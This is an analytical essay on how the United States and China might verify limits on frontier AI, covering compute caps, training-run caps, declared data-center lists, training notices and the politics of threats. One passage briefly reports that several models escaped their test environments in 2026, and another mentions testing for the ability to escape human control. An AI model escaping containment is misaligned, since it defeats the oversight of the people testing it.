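Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published a paper by 12 Chinese and Western researchers on what the two countries might verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could make more ambitious cooperation possible, because each country could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. It draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses the possibilities and limits of verification. The paper does not commit either government to anything.

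Much of the paper is about turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, a government could declare that none of its listed data centers ran a training job above an agreed size between January and June. Inspectors could look for evidence for or against that claim, but they couldn't test a promise to "develop AI responsibly."

Shih and colleagues describe three approaches to checking claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. For the claim about training jobs, oversight could mean having inspectors examine a developer's records and interview its staff. Proof could mean repeating part of the declared computation to see whether the results match. Infrastructure could mean monitoring the chips, network or electricity supply.

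The paper proposes starting with dialogue and mutual learning, to prepare for more capable AI that may require stronger measures. Before the governments could adopt practical arrangements, researchers would have to develop and test the methods, and work with public authorities and companies. Shih and colleagues also want both countries to be able to trust the research, because China has already alleged that Nvidia's chips pose security risks and would probably suspect any monitoring device that only Americans had designed.

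The United States and China may accept joint research on verification more readily than other kinds of cooperation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged it a suitable area in their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, reasoning that the danger of cooperation depends on how much it advances risky capabilities or exposes secrets.

The history of nuclear test bans suggests that this research should start well before negotiators need it. An essay in War on the Rocks recounts that negotiators failed to reach a comprehensive ban in 1963, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. An AI agreement could likewise cover large, visible data centers but leave out whatever inspectors cannot yet check.

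### Proposals to slow the frontier

Support for "pacing," or slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up, grew among American developers in 2026. In July, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In September, after several models escaped their test environments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also scaled back development. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

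Proposals for bringing China into such an effort differ in how much they would require. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to start gaining time at their September meeting and to issue a joint statement afterward. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed that the two countries agree on warning signs and on enforceable brakes that would apply when those signs appeared. Development could continue until then, so they would not have to agree now on how dangerous AI is. They would still have to agree on whether a warning sign had appeared, and the evidence might be inside a company's secret model.

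Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research and keep today's safe applications available. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the two countries do not trust each other.

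### Who gives up what

Any cap on computing power would have to start from a large US lead over China. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But a cap that put the two countries level would require the United States to give up most of its advantage.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, split in the proportions Epoch AI estimates for computing power added since 2022. The United States then has 72 units and China has 10. The table compares four possible rules.

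| Rule | United States | China | US compute for each unit in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at present levels | 72 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Both capped at China's present level | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Both capped at 40 units, once China reaches the cap | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Each adds 2.5 units a year, after ten years | 97 | 35 | 2.8 |

Under the first rule, neither country would lose any chips, but China would stay far behind for as long as the agreement lasted. The second would force the United States to shut down about 86% of its AI computing power. The third would force it to shut down 44% immediately, while China could quadruple its own computing power before reaching the cap.

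The last rule is a possible compromise. Neither country would have to shut anything down, and China's relative position would improve every year. The 2.5 units are roughly what Chinese factories produced in 2026, so China could keep up without foreign chips. But the United States probably added more than 30 units in 2026, so it would have to cut its growth by over 90%. American companies that have already ordered chips and borrowed money to build data centers would fight the rule, even if Chinese leaders accepted it.

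### Capping training runs instead

Limiting the size of each training run would avoid some of this problem. Both countries could keep all their chips and use them to run existing models, but neither could train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. For example, a run on 100,000 H100s that lasted 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would use

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

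If that were the cap, Colossus 2 could reach it in about a week. At the same efficiency, Huawei's Horinger campus could reach it in less than four months, although DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Huawei chips suggests it might take longer. An equal cap would therefore let China reach the same limit as the United States without first building seven times as many chips.

It would be the fairest cap to negotiate but one of the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them.

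A concealed site of 100,000 H100e, the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, could break this cap in about three months, while one of 10,000 would need about two and a half years. Smaller sites could break a much lower cap.

Yet the cap would have to fall over time to hold AI capability steady. If shared methods kept improving as fast as they did between October 2022 and March 2025, the cap would have to fall by more than half every year. After three years it would be about a twelfth of its original level, and a hidden site of 10,000 H100e could exceed it in about two and a half months.

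China would also object that American companies would keep their larger data centers, so if the agreement collapsed, the United States could resume large training runs much faster than China could. Dismantling those data centers would remove the threat but bring back the original problem of asking the United States to give up its lead.

### Would a threat bring China to the table?

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to hold back, or "throttle," China's AI development if China refuses a mutual deal. Tighter chip restrictions are the obvious way to do this. The United States would stop throttling if China agreed to pace AI development jointly.

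Whether Chinese leaders would accept a deal depends on what they expect without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expect China to reach 30% of the American total within ten years. They would reject a freeze at present levels, which would keep China at about 14%. If throttling convinced them that China would reach only 10% without a deal, they would prefer the freeze. The equal-additions rule would bring China to 36%, so they might accept it without any threat.

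But the same threat could make the United States less willing to compromise. A government that believed it could hold China at 10% would have little competitive reason to accept 36%. It would have to want the agreement for safety, because it feared its own companies' models as well as China's.

Past export controls offer mixed evidence of how China would respond to a threat. They slowed China's build-up, which supports the claim that the United States can set China back if it refuses an agreement. But they also strengthened China's drive to make its own chips and led it to get more of its computing power through smuggling. If a threat led to more smuggling, any later agreement would start with more chips that nobody could count.

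The United States may also have less left to threaten China with. The November 2026 chip rule tightened access to rented computing days before the Shenzhen meeting, with no announced concession from China. Bessent said afterward that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under license. Threatening to stop those sales would therefore put little pressure on China, though offering better chips might have more influence.

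### Smaller steps

The two countries could exchange information without limiting anyone's computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggested that they carefully share information about emerging threats and about how to detect dangerous capabilities in AI models, such as the ability to discover new pathogens or escape human control. Government officials could discuss some of this, and researchers outside government could discuss the less sensitive topics. Some details would have to stay private, because a very specific test for dangerous biological knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

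A list of declared data centers would address secrecy about computing power more directly. Each government could give the location, owner, power capacity and chip count of every site above an agreed size, and the other could compare the list with satellite images. If the size limit were set in megawatts, the United States could leave sites with much more computing power off its list than China could. At 100 megawatts, excluding cooling, a site with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips would have about 48,000 H100e, while one with Colossus 2's Nvidia chips would have about 118,000. A limit set in H100e would treat the countries more equally but be harder to check from outside.

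China would give up more secrecy than the United States, because outsiders already know a larger share of American sites. It might want something in return, such as easier access to chips. The US government would also need new powers before it could promise a complete list, since Trump revoked the order that would have made companies report their largest AI clusters.

Regular exchanges of national totals would be simpler. If China explained what its published figure counts and the United States released a comparable total, each government could check the other's figure against its own intelligence. Unverified figures would help analysts find contradictions, though they would not rule out hidden chips. A government that was later found to have lied would also find it harder to negotiate other agreements.

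The United States and China could also reduce surprise by notifying each other of large training runs. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A training notice could give the site, starting date and approximate amount of computation. Companies would object to telling competitors these details, but the governments could exchange notices confidentially, perhaps through the new incident channel.

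Notices would also need to be checked. A government could announce a larger run than it could carry out, much as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, or fail to announce the run it most wanted to hide. Notices would be most useful once the countries had declared their sites and chip counts, because the notices could then be compared with those declarations.

### The case against a deal

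Trump's main objection to slowing AI is that it would help China catch up. This is a persuasive argument against a slowdown by the United States alone. If both countries slow down, the effect depends on the terms, and a freeze would preserve the American lead. But Trump has also said "Whoever wins with AI wins," so he may not want any agreement that prevents the United States from getting further ahead.

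Bessent, who is running the talks, takes a similar view. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, he said American companies' technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models and that they needed to keep it. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

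Critics also fear cheating. American employees can speak to journalists and lawmakers more freely than Chinese employees can, so a violation in the United States may be more likely to become public. Wagman accepts that the two governments will not trust each other, but argues that restraint is rational if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This answers the objection in principle, but that confidence would have to come from methods that hardly anyone has tested against a determined government.

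China would also worry about cheating, because the United States could spare the chips for a secret training run much more easily. A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would take more than 2% of China's estimated computing power, but only about 0.3% of the American total if the 72-to-10 split is right.

Another concern is that talks could help a rival. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that accusations of AI theft have added to the mistrust between the two countries, although experts see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. Former US officials counter in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to continue the dialogue, because the United States knows less about Chinese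 AI than China can learn about American AI from public sources. However, making this argument publicly may also lead Chinese officials to be more careful about what they reveal.
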